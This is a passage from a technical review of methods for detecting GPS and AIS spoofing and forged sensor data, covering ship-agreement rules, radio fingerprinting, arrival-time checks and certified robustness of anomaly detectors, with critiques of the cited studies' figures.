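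Even a sudden jump could escape detection. If a ship's position jumps 40 km and then follows a smooth false track, the gap shrinks to 30 km at the next report, then 22.5 km, and falls below 5 km after eight anomalous reports. Those eight minutes are far less than the required 70% of 30 minutes. This assumes that the filter also updates on reports that fail a check; the paper doesn't describe an exception. The rules are therefore best at catching positions that keep jumping back and forth or move impossibly fast.

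It is hard for an attacker to make all the ships in a region appear to drift slowly, though. All receivers that lock on to the same false signals compute almost the same position. If two ships are 10 km apart, at most one ship's reported position can start drifting from its true position, and the other's has to jump. Gradual drift therefore suits an attacker who follows one particular ship, or a crew that falsifies its own reports and needs no GPS transmitter.

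The second stage discards both cases because each involves only one ship. The crew of the tanker *Hyperion*, which carried Russian oil and came under Western sanctions in 2025, probably forged its position reports. The ship repeatedly appeared to circle inland near Vladivostok while other ships in the same corridor reported normally. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that probably did something similar, depending on how strictly they counted. To confirm such a case, an analyst needs evidence from outside the track, such as the radio signal that carried the report.

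### Other tests of agreement

Two other studies from 2026 measure agreement between ships differently. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, present a public tool that has collected AIS reports from shore stations since December 2025. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, analysed 966 million messages from the waters around South Korea. (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation systems such as GPS, and RFI means radio-frequency interference.)

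| Study | Sign on one ship | Agreement required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raymaker and colleagues | 70% of points anomalous in 30 minutes | five line crossings within 50 km |
| Winkel and colleagues | one implausible jump | two ships whose jumps start within about 10 km of each other and end within about 10 metres |
| Park and colleagues | implied speed of at least 58 knots, or an unusually long gap | a cluster in space and time in which at least 60% of the ships are anomalous |

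The Korean data show how much the agreement rule matters. After removing duplicated identity numbers and repeated old messages, Park and colleagues still had about a million reports that implied impossible motion. Only 424 of these belonged to the 48 events they finally judged consistent with spoofing. About 870,000 of the rest came from just 76 ships, apparently with faulty equipment. A detector that scored each ship alone would have given an operator far too many alerts to check.

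SeaSpoofFinder needs only one position jump per ship, so it can detect ships whose reported positions jump once and then follow a smooth false track. It found repeated events in the Baltic, the Black Sea and near Murmansk. The reported positions of ships in Haifa harbour jumped to the same Jordanian airport that Raymaker and colleagues had identified in data from a year earlier. Both studies also found anomalies near Kaliningrad. Raymaker and colleagues count that zone as newly identified, but Winkel and colleagues cite earlier reports of spoofing there.

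The looser rule causes false alarms. Around Amsterdam, some ships briefly appear to jump as far as Africa, and these jumps pass both stages. The pattern seems to recur daily, and Winkel and colleagues suspect faults in the data. Agreement between ships rules out a fault on a single ship, but not a fault in a receiver or data feed that many ships share.

SeaSpoofFinder discards jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west, because an error in transmitting or decoding a single coordinate can produce them. This casts doubt on one of the 22 strong zones, in the Gulf of Mexico, which consists of such jumps. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships appeared to jump along those two axes, in a pattern that extended over thousands of kilometres.

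Because the jumps were simultaneous, Raymaker and colleagues take them as a sign of spoofing. The same jumps appear in NOAA's data, which makes an error in one company's software less likely. But if the two feeds share some shore receivers, a fault in those receivers could affect both. Spoofing is less certain in this zone than in the zones in the Black Sea or the Red Sea.

Gaps in ships' reports are harder to interpret than jumps in position. Near St. Petersburg, SeaSpoofFinder received no positions for three days from an area of about 25 by 50 km. Winkel and colleagues couldn't tell whether interference or poor reception had caused the gap.

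Park and colleagues propose a simple check for when several neighbouring ships go silent together. If messages from elsewhere are still arriving, they count the silence as possible jamming, in which a strong signal drowns out GPS. If the whole feed has stopped, they count it as a data failure. They found 98 events of possible jamming. The check rules out a complete failure of the feed as the cause of these events, but not a broken shore receiver, which could silence one stretch of coast while the rest of the feed carried on.

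The results of the two larger studies also don't agree well. None of the 31 zones has its centre in the Korean study area, although the two data sets overlap from late November to the end of December 2024. The 48 Korean events may have been too short or too small to meet the other study's stricter rules, or some of them may be false alarms. South Korea's military announced GPS jamming in early November 2024 but did not give the times and places needed to check individual events.

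### A neural detector trained on simulated attacks

A detector inside the GPS receiver has much better data than an analyst with AIS reports. Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz (2025), in *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, trained neural networks on the receiver's apparent distances to the satellites, which it works out from signal delays. For satellite $l$, the distance is

$$\rho^l=\|p^l-p\|+b+\text{noise}$$

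where $p^l$ is the satellite's position, $p$ the receiver's, and $b$ the error of the receiver's clock. The networks don't use $\rho$ directly but its second difference, $\rho_k-2\rho_{k-1}+\rho_{k-2}$. This removes the huge constant part and leaves something close to acceleration, so a false sudden movement stands out.

Real recordings of attacks are scarce, so the researchers simulated aircraft landing at random places on Earth, with over 67,000 sequences for training and 1,000 for testing. The attacks shifted the aircraft's position by 300 to 1,000 metres, well below the 5 km limit in the ship rules. In half of the attacks, the spoofer tracked one aircraft and shifted its position smoothly. In the other half, the spoofer sent the same false signals to a whole region, which made the position jump at the start and end of the attack.

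The best network, based on a transformer, misclassified 0.16% of moments overall, with error rates of 0.31% for targeted attacks and 0.03% for regional ones. In the test signal, 22% of which was spoofed, it missed about 0.5% of the spoofed moments and wrongly flagged about 0.06% of the normal ones.

These figures show that a network can recognise the traces this simulator leaves, which are the steps and the small errors a spoofer makes in estimating the victim's position. The same simulator produced the training and test data, so the test can't show whether real attacks leave the same traces. Real attacks look more complicated in at least one busy area. *Shipborne Observations near the Kaliningrad Border* (2025), by GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University, describes a mixture of spoofing and jamming from several separate transmitters. The simulation includes missing satellite signals, but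 each attack has one spoofer and no jamming. Zelinka and colleagues say that real-world use needs further study.

Other detectors have performed poorly when the data changed. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) cites an earlier autoencoder-based detector designed to work across data sets. Its accuracy on TEXBAT DS7, a public test recording of a spoofing attack, was 44%, lower than the 50% expected from random guessing.

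### Real spoofing in an unfamiliar place

The closest published test of a learned detector on real spoofing at a new location involves a car. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared the movement implied by GPS with the movement the car's own sensors measured. They trained five kinds of network on one set of recordings, then applied the networks unchanged to recordings from another location, where trees partly blocked the sky.

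On held-out data from the first set, the networks missed 4 to 6% of the spoofed moments and had a false alarm rate of about 1%. At the new location they missed less than 0.2%, but the false alarm rate rose to between 9 and 13%. The networks still gave almost every spoofed moment a higher score than any normal one, so a higher threshold would have removed most of the false alarms. But an operator would need labelled recordings from the new location to choose that threshold.

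The low miss rate may also overstate how well the networks detect spoofing. At the new location, the normal and the spoofed data came from separate recording sessions, so any other difference between the sessions would have made the two kinds of data easier to tell apart. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) describes a related detector that raises an alarm only when the evidence persists. Its false alarm rate on an external data set was 1.3%, but its score for detecting whole attacks fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

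An analyst on shore can't use the car's method with AIS data, because a ship's reported speed and course normally come from the same GPS receiver as its position. A crew could use it on board with an instrument that measures speed through the water. No learned ship detector appears to have been tested on real spoofing in a region absent from its training data.

The zones found by Raymaker and colleagues could support such a test. For instance, a model could be trained without data from the Black Sea and then tested there. But the labels would come from rules that ignore small displacements and slow drift, so if the model correctly flagged a ship whose reported position was slowly drifting, the test would count that as a false alarm.

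Comparing ships could make learned detectors more usable. If one moment in a thousand is spoofed and a detector has a false alarm rate of 9%, only about 1% of its alerts are real. If five neighbouring ships each ran this detector and their errors were independent, all five would raise a false alarm together in about six of every million moments without spoofing. Their errors would not be fully independent, since poor reception can affect all five ships at once, just as the trees probably affected every recording at the car's second location.

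## Checking who sent a ship's report by its radio signal

A method that looks for agreement between ships discards cases where a crew falsifies its own ship's position or a forger broadcasts under another ship's name, because neighbouring ships are not affected. The radio signal offers separate evidence. Each AIS message identifies its sender by a number, the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), which anyone can rewrite. The transmitter's electronics are harder to change, and their small imperfections shift the signal's frequency and distort its waveform in a pattern that engineers call a radio fingerprint.

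In *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether a learned detector can recognise ships by their radio signals. They recorded AIS signals at the Bosphorus, the strait that runs through Istanbul, over 13 days in September 2026, using one antenna and a small radio receiver plugged into a computer. They had to make their own recordings because ordinary AIS feeds contain the decoded messages but not the waveform.

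### Enrolling known ships

Each message arrives as a short burst. The researchers kept 10.7 milliseconds from the middle of each burst, which gives 512 samples of the wave's strength and phase. They trained a convolutional network (the encoder) to tell which of 35 ships had sent each burst, then held its parameters fixed. Just before its final output, the encoder turns a burst into a list of 512 numbers, and bursts from the same transmitter tend to produce similar lists.

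To enrol a ship, the detector stores the lists from that ship's bursts. When a new burst arrives with list $\phi$, the detector adds up the distances to the ten nearest stored lists $\phi_{(i)}$:

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left\|\phi-\phi_{(i)}\right\|$$

A large $D$ means that the burst resembles no enrolled ship. The detector judges whether $D$ is large by comparing it with the distances of 5,825 genuine bursts that the researchers kept out of training. The share of those bursts with a larger distance is $p$. If $p=0.01$, only 1% of them were more unusual than this one.

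### Adding up the evidence

A single odd burst proves little, but a ship under way sends one every 2 to 10 seconds. The detector therefore groups bursts by the MMSI they claim and keeps a running score $g$ with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, a method that dates from the 1950s:

$$g_t=\max\left(0,\;g_{t-1}+\ln\frac{\alpha}{p_t}\right),\qquad g_0=0,\quad\alpha=0.095$$

A burst with $p$ below 0.095 raises the score, and a more ordinary burst lowers it. The detector raises an alert when $g$ reaches a threshold $h$. The table shows an invented run with $h=6$.

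| Burst | Genuine ship: $p$ | Change | $g$ | Unknown ship: $p$ | Change | $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | −1.84 | 0 | 0.02 | +1.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.04 | +0.87 | 0.87 | 0.01 | +2.25 | 3.81 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −1.30 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.46 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −2.13 | 0 | 0.005 | +2.94 | 6.30 (alert) |

The genuine ship's second burst would have set off a rule that flags any single burst with $p$ below 0.05. Here the next burst cancels its effect on the score. The unknown ship's third burst looks fairly ordinary, but the evidence from its earlier bursts carries over. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of ordinary bursts can't lower it so far that it could hide later odd ones.

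On the Bosphorus data, CUSUM's thresholds averaged 36.6 and each burst from an unknown ship added an average of 2.22 to the running sum, so an alert should take about 16 bursts. The measured median was 16.4 bursts, or half a minute to three minutes of traffic. CUSUM caught 85.3% of the runs of 50 bursts from unknown ships, compared with 65.9% for a test that judged each burst alone, with both set to a 5% false alarm rate. Runs of 100 bursts brought no further gain.

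Collecting 16 bursts from a ship takes more than a day and a half where satellites pick up only ten of its messages a day. Satellite recordings also may not preserve the radio fingerprint well enough to identify the ship.

### Unknown transmitter or false identity

For each stream of bursts, Abdul Razak and colleagues check whether the transmitter belongs to any enrolled ship and whether it belongs to the ship whose MMSI it sends. For the second check, the detector measures distances only to the claimed ship's stored bursts.

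They compare the tests by AUROC, the probability that a stream from the wrong transmitter scores higher than a genuine one. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. All the figures in the table come from traffic recorded at least ten days after enrolment, in runs of 50 bursts. The last column gives the share of runs that the identity test detects at a false-alarm rate of 4.9%.

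| Transmitter | Identity it claims | AUROC, "any enrolled ship?" | AUROC, "the claimed ship?" | Detected by identity test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolled | another enrolled ship, at random | 0.500 | 0.991 | 98.4% |
| Enrolled | the enrolled ship it most resembles | 0.500 | 0.984 | 93.5% |
| Unknown | an enrolled ship, at random | 0.956 | 0.989 | 97.9% |
| Unknown | the enrolled ship it most resembles | 0.956 | 0.944 | 58.0% |

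The test for unknown transmitters scores exactly 0.500 on enrolled ships because it doesn't use the MMSI. An enrolled ship's fingerprint is on file, so its bursts get the same scores whether it sends its own MMSI or a false one.

The identity test catches nearly all of these false claims, but only 58% of runs in which an unknown ship claims to be the enrolled ship it most resembles. A forger would need the encoder and the enrolment data to choose that identity reliably. The test for unknown transmitters detects 88.8% of unknown ships at its own threshold, so the researchers recommend running both tests, though they didn't measure the combination. If an alert from either test counts, the false alarm rate could approach 10%, the sum of the two tests' rates.

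An unknown transmitter is often harmless. Of the 67 ships in the test window, 32 were not enrolled, and a newly arrived ship's transmitter should not match any enrolled one. An unknown transmitter becomes suspicious when its reports carry an enrolled ship's MMSI.

### Drift and the cost of false alarms

If genuine bursts keep behaving as they did at enrolment, $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of $-\ln p$ is then 1, so a genuine burst should change the score by $\ln 0.095+1=-1.354$ on average, before the floor at zero applies. The researchers measured −1.352 when they split one session's bursts at random into training and test sets. The average was about −0.87 half an hour after enrolment and −0.74 after ten days, so most of the shift appears within the first half hour. It doesn't show up in the random split because 91% of the test bursts lay within a minute of a training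 burst from the same ship.

When genuine scores fall more slowly, they are more likely to reach the threshold by chance. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms at enrolment gave 20.9% ten days later. The researchers therefore reset it using the first quarter of the enrolled ships' new traffic, which took under five hours to collect. They chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of those runs raised an alert.

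On the remaining traffic, the detector caught 88.8% of runs from unknown ships, with a false alarm rate of 5.3%. Across five separately trained encoders, that rate ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%, so an operator who sets a target of 5% may get nearly twice that. Resetting on only the first tenth of the traffic lowered the false alarm rate to 2.2% but also lowered detection to 71.4%.

Resetting the threshold doesn't require examples of attacks, but the traffic used must be free of them. A forger already transmitting under an enrolled MMSI would raise the threshold, which is a form of poisoning. The study doesn't measure the size of this effect. To guard against it, an operator could reset the threshold using only ships whose identity a port authority has confirmed.

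Even a 5% false alarm rate per run produces many alerts. When the detector ran continuously at a threshold of 38.7, it raised a false alarm about every 433 bursts. The theoretical guarantee is more than $10^{14}$ bursts between false alarms, but it assumes independent bursts and no drift. A ship that reports every ten seconds sends 433 bursts in 72 minutes, so thirty such ships would produce a false alarm about every two and a half minutes. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% per run reduces detection to about 64%, even with the threshold chosen on the test data.

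### What one receiver can't settle

All the recordings come from one receiver at one site. A receiver adds its own imperfections to every signal, so ships enrolled at one station may need enrolling again at another. The AUROC for unknown transmitters was lower with 35 ships enrolled (0.956) than with ten (0.992), because an unknown transmitter is more likely to resemble one of the enrolled ships when there are more of them. Four of the 31 unknown ships accounted for most of the failures. A port that enrolled thousands of ships would probably have many more lookalikes.

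Message content explains little of the encoder's result. The segment it receives excludes the MMSI but includes position, course and speed, so the encoder could have been recognising a ship's route instead of its hardware. To test this, the researchers trained encoders on two shorter segments of equal length, one with longitude, latitude and course and one without any position or motion data. The AUROC for unknown ships was 0.891 with these data and 0.873 without them. For enrolled ships under a false name, the encoder trained without them did slightly better.

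The study used signals from ordinary ships, not from forgers. The unknown transmitters were ships the researchers hadn't enrolled, and the false claims came from scoring one ship's bursts against another's file. The researchers labelled each burst by the MMSI it contained, so a ship already using a false identity at enrolment would have been recorded under that identity.

Each test stream also came from a single transmitter. If a forger uses a ship's MMSI while that ship is still transmitting nearby, the genuine bursts offset some of the evidence of forgery. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, if half the bursts are forged, the score in the unknown-transmitter test grows by $(2.22-0.74)/2=0.74$ per burst and needs about 49 bursts to reach 36.6. If a quarter are forged, the expected growth is zero.

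The study also leaves out deliberate imitation of a fingerprint. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) showed in *Replicating the Signature* that an attacker with different hardware can imitate a Bluetooth device's fingerprint over the air. Nobody seems to have tried this against the Bosphorus detector, so its figures apply to forgers who change the message but not their transmitter's waveform. Imitating a fingerprint takes more equipment and skill than typing in another MMSI, but an adaptive attacker would try it.

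### When the right transmitter reports the wrong place

A genuine transmitter can still report a false position. Under GPS spoofing or self-spoofing, the ship sends the message with its usual radio fingerprint and correct MMSI. The tanker *Hyperion* would have passed checks of both while it appeared to circle inland.

Ground receivers can check the reported position itself by comparing when a message reaches each of them. Researchers have developed this method mostly for aircraft, which also broadcast their positions without authentication. *Crowd-GPS-Sec* (Jansen, Schäfer and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system built on the OpenSky Network, whose volunteers record aircraft messages and share them online.

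If a transmitter at $x$ sends a message at time $t_0$, a receiver at $r_i$ hears it at $t_i=t_0+\|x-r_i\|/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Nobody on the ground can trust the sender's $t_0$, but it drops out when two receivers compare their times:

$$t_i-t_j=\frac{\|x-r_i\|-\|x-r_j\|}{c}$$

Suppose an aircraft reports that it is 30 km from receiver A and 60 km from receiver B. Its message should reach B 100 microseconds after A. If the delay is only 40 microseconds, the transmitter is 12 km farther from B than from A, and the reported position is false. But two receivers can't locate the aircraft, because every point on a curved surface gives the same delay, and a false position on that surface would also pass the check. Four receivers give three independent delays, which are usually enough to fix a position in three dimensions. For a ship at sea level, three receivers are generally enough.

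Receivers need accurate clocks because a timing error of one microsecond corresponds to a distance error of 300 metres. *Improving Aircraft Localization* (2022) describes a competition in which the best entries located aircraft to within 25 metres with synchronised receivers and 78 metres when most receivers were unsynchronised.

According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Protecting aircraft and drones from cyber-attacks*, Crowd-GPS-Sec detects GPS spoofing within two seconds and locates the spoofer to within 150 metres in less than 15 minutes. These results need some caution because, according to *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*, earlier evaluations, including the one from 2018, typically assumed clean data and simulated the attacks.

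The method also needs several receivers to pick up the same message. If six receivers are within range and each independently has a 50% chance of picking up a message, 98% of messages will reach at least one receiver, but only 34% will reach four or more. Volunteers also don't place their receivers where the geometry would best suit the method. Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic (2016), in *A Localization Approach for Crowdsourced Air Traffic Communication Networks*, replaced the direct calculation with a nearest-neighbour search over a grid of positions, which extended coverage by a factor of up to 2.5.

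Ships are harder to check this way than aircraft. Receivers can pick up a high-flying aircraft from hundreds of kilometres away, but coastal stations pick up ships only within about 20 to 30 nautical miles. The stations also tend to lie in a line along the shore. Suppose three of them are 10 km apart on a straight coast and a ship is 40 km straight out from the middle one. Its message reaches the outer two 4.1 microseconds after the middle one. If the ship were 50 km out, the delay would be 3.3 microseconds, so a timing error of less than one microsecond could hide a false position 10 km from the true one. A shift of 10 km along the coast would be much easier to detect, because it changes the delay between the outer stations by about 16 microseconds.

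Arrival times are harder to forge than coordinates because a single transmitter in the wrong place can't produce the right delays at every station. Forging them is still possible, however. *Investigation of Multi-device Location Spoofing Attacks on Air Traffic Control* (Moser, Leu and colleagues, 2016) examines attacks by several coordinated transmitters.

This stronger evidence is available only within range of suitable receivers. A fingerprint check needs one nearby receiver that saves the waveform and has already enrolled the ship, and a full position check needs three or four receivers with accurate clocks. A strait with stations on both shores could support both checks. On the high seas, an analyst usually has only the decoded messages that satellites pick up, and must rely on what the ship reports.

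## Guarantees against limited changes to a time series

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far against particular forgeries, and a forger may find one they didn't try. A certificate is a proof that, for a given input, no change within a stated distance alters the detector's decision. If the method relies on random sampling, this guarantee can be wrong with a small stated probability, such as one in a thousand.

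In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first certificate for anomaly detectors that uses dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that aligns two series in time before comparing them. The certificate works with any trained detector without retraining.

### From noisy copies to a guarantee

The method builds on randomised smoothing. The operator adds random noise to every reading in a window, scores the noisy copy, repeats this 1,000 times, and uses the median score instead of the original one. A small change to the window hardly moves this median, because the noisy copies of the changed window largely overlap with those of the original.

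Earlier forms of smoothing used the mean. The guarantee for a mean depends on the highest and lowest possible outputs, so it is worthless for an anomaly score with no upper limit. For programs that locate objects in images, *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) switched to the median and other percentiles, which a few extreme outputs barely affect.

Let $f$ be the anomaly score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $h_p(x)$ the $p$-th percentile of the scores of noisy copies of window $x$. The pointwise distance $\|x-x'\|$ is the square root of the summed squared differences between the readings of two windows. For every $x'$ within pointwise distance $r$ of $x$,

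$$h_{\underline{p}}(x)\le h_p(x')\le h_{\overline{p}}(x),\qquad \underline{p}=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),\quad \overline{p}=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the detector raises an alert, the operator looks for the lowest percentile $\underline{p}$ at which the score is still above the threshold, and calculates

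$$r=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})\right)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p=0.5$ and $\underline{p}=0.0228$, this gives $r=0.5\times(0+2.0)=1.0$. If 97.7% of the noisy copies score above the threshold, no change of pointwise size up to 1.0 can suppress the alert. With only 1,000 copies, the operator has to allow for sampling error. To claim this radius with an error probability of 0.001, at most about 9 copies may score below the threshold, rather than the 23 or so that make up 2.28% of 1,000.

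### Why pointwise distance overstates a small shift

Suppose a sensor reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and a second recording shows the same pulse one step earlier: 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The readings differ by 1 at two steps, so the pointwise distance is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. DTW may match a reading with one at a nearby time, so it pairs the two pulses and gives a distance of 0. Formally, it searches all permitted alignments $\pi$, which must keep the readings in order and use each at least once:

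$$\mathrm{DTW}(x,x')=\min_{\pi}\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}(x_i-x'_j)^2}$$

Liu and colleagues limit the alignment to readings at most $w$ steps apart, with $w=4$ by default.

Because DTW ignores small shifts, a window can be close to the original by DTW and far from it pointwise. To turn the pointwise guarantee $r$ into a DTW guarantee $e$, they therefore need to know how much pointwise distance an attacker can gain almost for free by shifting the signal in time. They bound this with an envelope. For each step $i$, let $U_i$ and $L_i$ be the highest and lowest readings within $w$ steps. The slack $\Delta_i$ is the larger of $U_i-x_i$ and $x_i-L_i$, the distance that the reading can move without leaving the range of its neighbours. $R$ is the total slack, $\sqrt{\sum_i\Delta_i^2}$, and $M$ is the largest slack at any one step. With several sensors, each step combines the slack of all of them.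 If $r$ is at most $R$, the theorem gives no guarantee, so $e=0$. If $r$ is larger than $R$, the radius is

$$e=\sqrt{(r^2-R^2)+M^2}-M$$

With $r=1.0$, $R=0.8$ and $M=0.3$, the formula gives $e=\sqrt{0.45}-0.3$, or about 0.37.

A rapidly varying signal may get no guarantee. If a reading alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, each step has a slack of 0.2, and over a window of 50 steps $R$ is $0.2\sqrt{50}$, or 1.41, which exceeds $r=1.0$, so $e=0$. A constant signal has no slack, so it keeps the full radius of 1.0. More sensors also add slack, and Liu and colleagues blame high channel counts and variable data for weak results on two of their data sets.

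### An error in the radius

The formula appears to overstate the guarantee. The proof is meant to find the smallest movement outside the envelope that brings the total change to $r$. It assumes that an attacker uses up the slack at every step and puts all the remaining change on the step with the most slack. Spreading the remaining change over all steps in proportion to their slack requires a smaller movement, $r-R$. This reduces the guarantee in the worked example from 0.37 to 0.2.

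The difference matters, for example, for a signal of 50 readings that starts flat, climbs in 47 equal steps and levels off, with $w=1$, $r=1.0$ and $R=0.8$. Here $M$ is 0.115 and the printed formula gives a radius of 0.50. An attacker who moves the climb one step earlier and raises it by 0.031 changes the signal by only 0.21 in DTW distance, which is within that radius. But the pointwise distance is just over 1.0, so the smoothing guarantee no longer applies.

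The basic idea still works with the smaller radius, $r-R$. The published radii need recalculating, but the share of windows with some guarantee stays the same, because both formulas give a positive radius whenever $r$ exceeds $R$.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested three neural detectors, COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS, on data that include spacecraft telemetry, server loads, card transactions and water measurements. (They refer to seven data sets in the text but report results for eight.) The table shows the published radii for six of the 24 combinations of detector and data set at $\sigma=0.5$.

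| Data and detector | Original F1 | Smoothed F1 | Mean radius | Windows with a guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCR-1, DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 0.351 | 75% |
| Servers (SMD), DeepSVDDTS | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.255 | 94% |
| Water, TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 0.120 | 99% |
| Mars rover (MSL), COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 56% |
| SWAN, TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.013 | 11% |
| Card transactions, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9% |

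Smoothing raised F1 in 13 of the 24 combinations and lowered it in 11, by as much as 0.23. The paper describes this as minimal degradation, which fits most of the results but not the worst ones. More noise increases the radius but lowers F1. For COUTA on the server data, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2.0 increased the mean radius from 0.083 to 0.456 and reduced F1 from 0.624 to 0.315.

Some of the largest reported radii can't be right for the stated settings. With 1,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, the lowest percentile one can bound is about the 0.7th, which limits $r$ to about 1.23 at $\sigma=0.5$. A DTW radius can't exceed $r$, but the paper reports maximum radii as high as 2.35.

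The headline gain of 18.7 percentage points in F1 comes from a separate test in which an attacker could change each window by a DTW distance of 1.0. All the figures are for COUTA.

| Data | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | Pointwise certificate, attacked | DTW certificate, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
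| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

These results don't follow from the certificate. With COUTA at the default noise, no window in the four data sets had a certified radius above 0.54, so the proof covered none of these attacks. The defended detector also doesn't use DTW to make its decision, which depends only on whether the median score passes the threshold. Its advantage over the pointwise defence must come from another difference, probably that it uses a median or that it removes noise from the copies before scoring them.

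The size of the gains is uncertain too. The undefended COUTA scored 0.675 on the server data in the main comparison and 0.575 in the attack test, a difference as large as some of the gains. On MSL, the defended detector scored higher under attack than without one (0.784 against 0.706). All the F1 scores are point-adjusted, so one alert counts as finding a whole anomalous stretch, which can inflate the scores.

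On the satellite data (SMAP), with $\sigma=1.0$, COUTA had an F1 of 0.96 without an attack, but the certificate guarantees an F1 of only about 0.5 against evasion attempts within a DTW distance of 0.2. Even the 0.5 figure relies on the overstated radius.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computing but give no run times. If a detector needs 5 milliseconds per window, scoring 1,000 copies one after another would take 5 seconds, which is too slow for a plant that reports every second. The copies can easily be scored in parallel, though, because each score doesn't depend on the others.

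### Small changes and real forgeries

Suppose the drain valve in the tank example has a true outflow of 0.90 throughout a window of 50 readings, and a forger reports 0.58. Aligning two flat lines doesn't bring them closer, so the DTW distance is $0.32\sqrt{50}$, or about 2.3. At the default noise of $\sigma=0.5$, the mean certified radii ranged from 0.011 to 0.351. If readings run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 covers a constant shift of at most 0.014 in one sensor. That may be enough for slight miscalibration, but not for a forger who replaces a whole channel, as in the concealment attacks on water plants. Removing a channel can cause an equally large change, depending on how the software fills the gap.

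The operator also sees only the window that arrives, which may already be forged. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the DTW study, points out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different decision and doesn't establish that the current decision is correct or the input genuine. In the tank, the forged readings equal those of normal running, so they would receive the same "no alert" with the same radius. A classifier that gave every input the same answer would be certified on all of them. COUTA came close to this on the card data, with guarantees for 99.9% of windows and an F1 of almost zero.

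An operator can still conclude that if the forger changed the window by less than $e$, the detector would have made the same decision about the true data. But someone who controls a sensor can usually report any value, so the operator has no reason to assume such a limit. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search for a successful forgery, and recommend restricting access to the certificates.

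*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends guarantees based on pointwise distances as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and as a way to end the cycle in which new attacks defeat each defence. They make sense as a minimum requirement, since a detector that changes its verdict after a shift of 0.014 is unreliable even when nobody is forging data. For forged sensors, however, a guarantee is more useful if it assumes a limit on how many sensors an attacker controls, but not on the size of each change.

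### Guarantees that count altered sensors

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) offers a guarantee of this kind for image classifiers. The method hides all but a few randomly chosen pixels, classifies what remains, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. An altered pixel can affect only the votes in which it is visible.

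In a hypothetical plant with 50 sensors, where each vote uses 5 of them, one forged sensor can influence 10% of the votes, two can influence 19%, and four can influence 35%. A decision with 90% of the votes therefore still holds if four sensors are forged, whatever values they report. Seven forged sensors can influence 55% of the votes, enough to overturn even a unanimous decision. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) notes that the settings limit every ablation certificate in this way, however good the classifier is.

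Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, replace the random choice of inputs used in randomised ablation with fixed, separate groups. They train one model on each group and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each altered input can change at most one vote, so a majority of 16 to 5 survives any five altered inputs. The guarantee involves no sampling error, and it also holds if the attacker forged the same inputs throughout the training data, provided the labels are genuine, because each of those inputs still reaches only one model. Randomised ablation does not protect against such poisoning.

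The table compares the two methods, with randomised ablation in an improved version. "Inputs tolerated" is the median over the test set.

| Task | Inputs | Inputs tolerated: ablation / groups | Accuracy: ablation / groups | Seconds per certified prediction: ablation / groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature, within 3°C | 128 | 1 / 4 | 75.2% / 76.1% | 0.31 / 0.0001 |
| House prices, within 15% | 352 | 1 / 3 | 67.2% / 65.5% | 0.38 / 0.00035 |
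| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 1,024 | 10 / 13 | 64.7% / 62.4% | 5.4 / 0.0073 |

Separate groups are more robust and faster than ablation at a similar accuracy. Part of their advantage on the first two tasks comes from decision trees, which ablation can't use, but they still did better when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted them to linear models.

Each input in these tests is a single reading from a sensor. A window of 50 readings from one sensor therefore contains 50 inputs, which would all have to go to the same model. An intruder who breaks into a controller can forge readings from all its sensors, which suggests grouping sensors by controller. A unanimous vote could then withstand the compromise of at most four of BATADAL's nine controllers, or one of WADI's three.

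### Counting gaps and forgeries together

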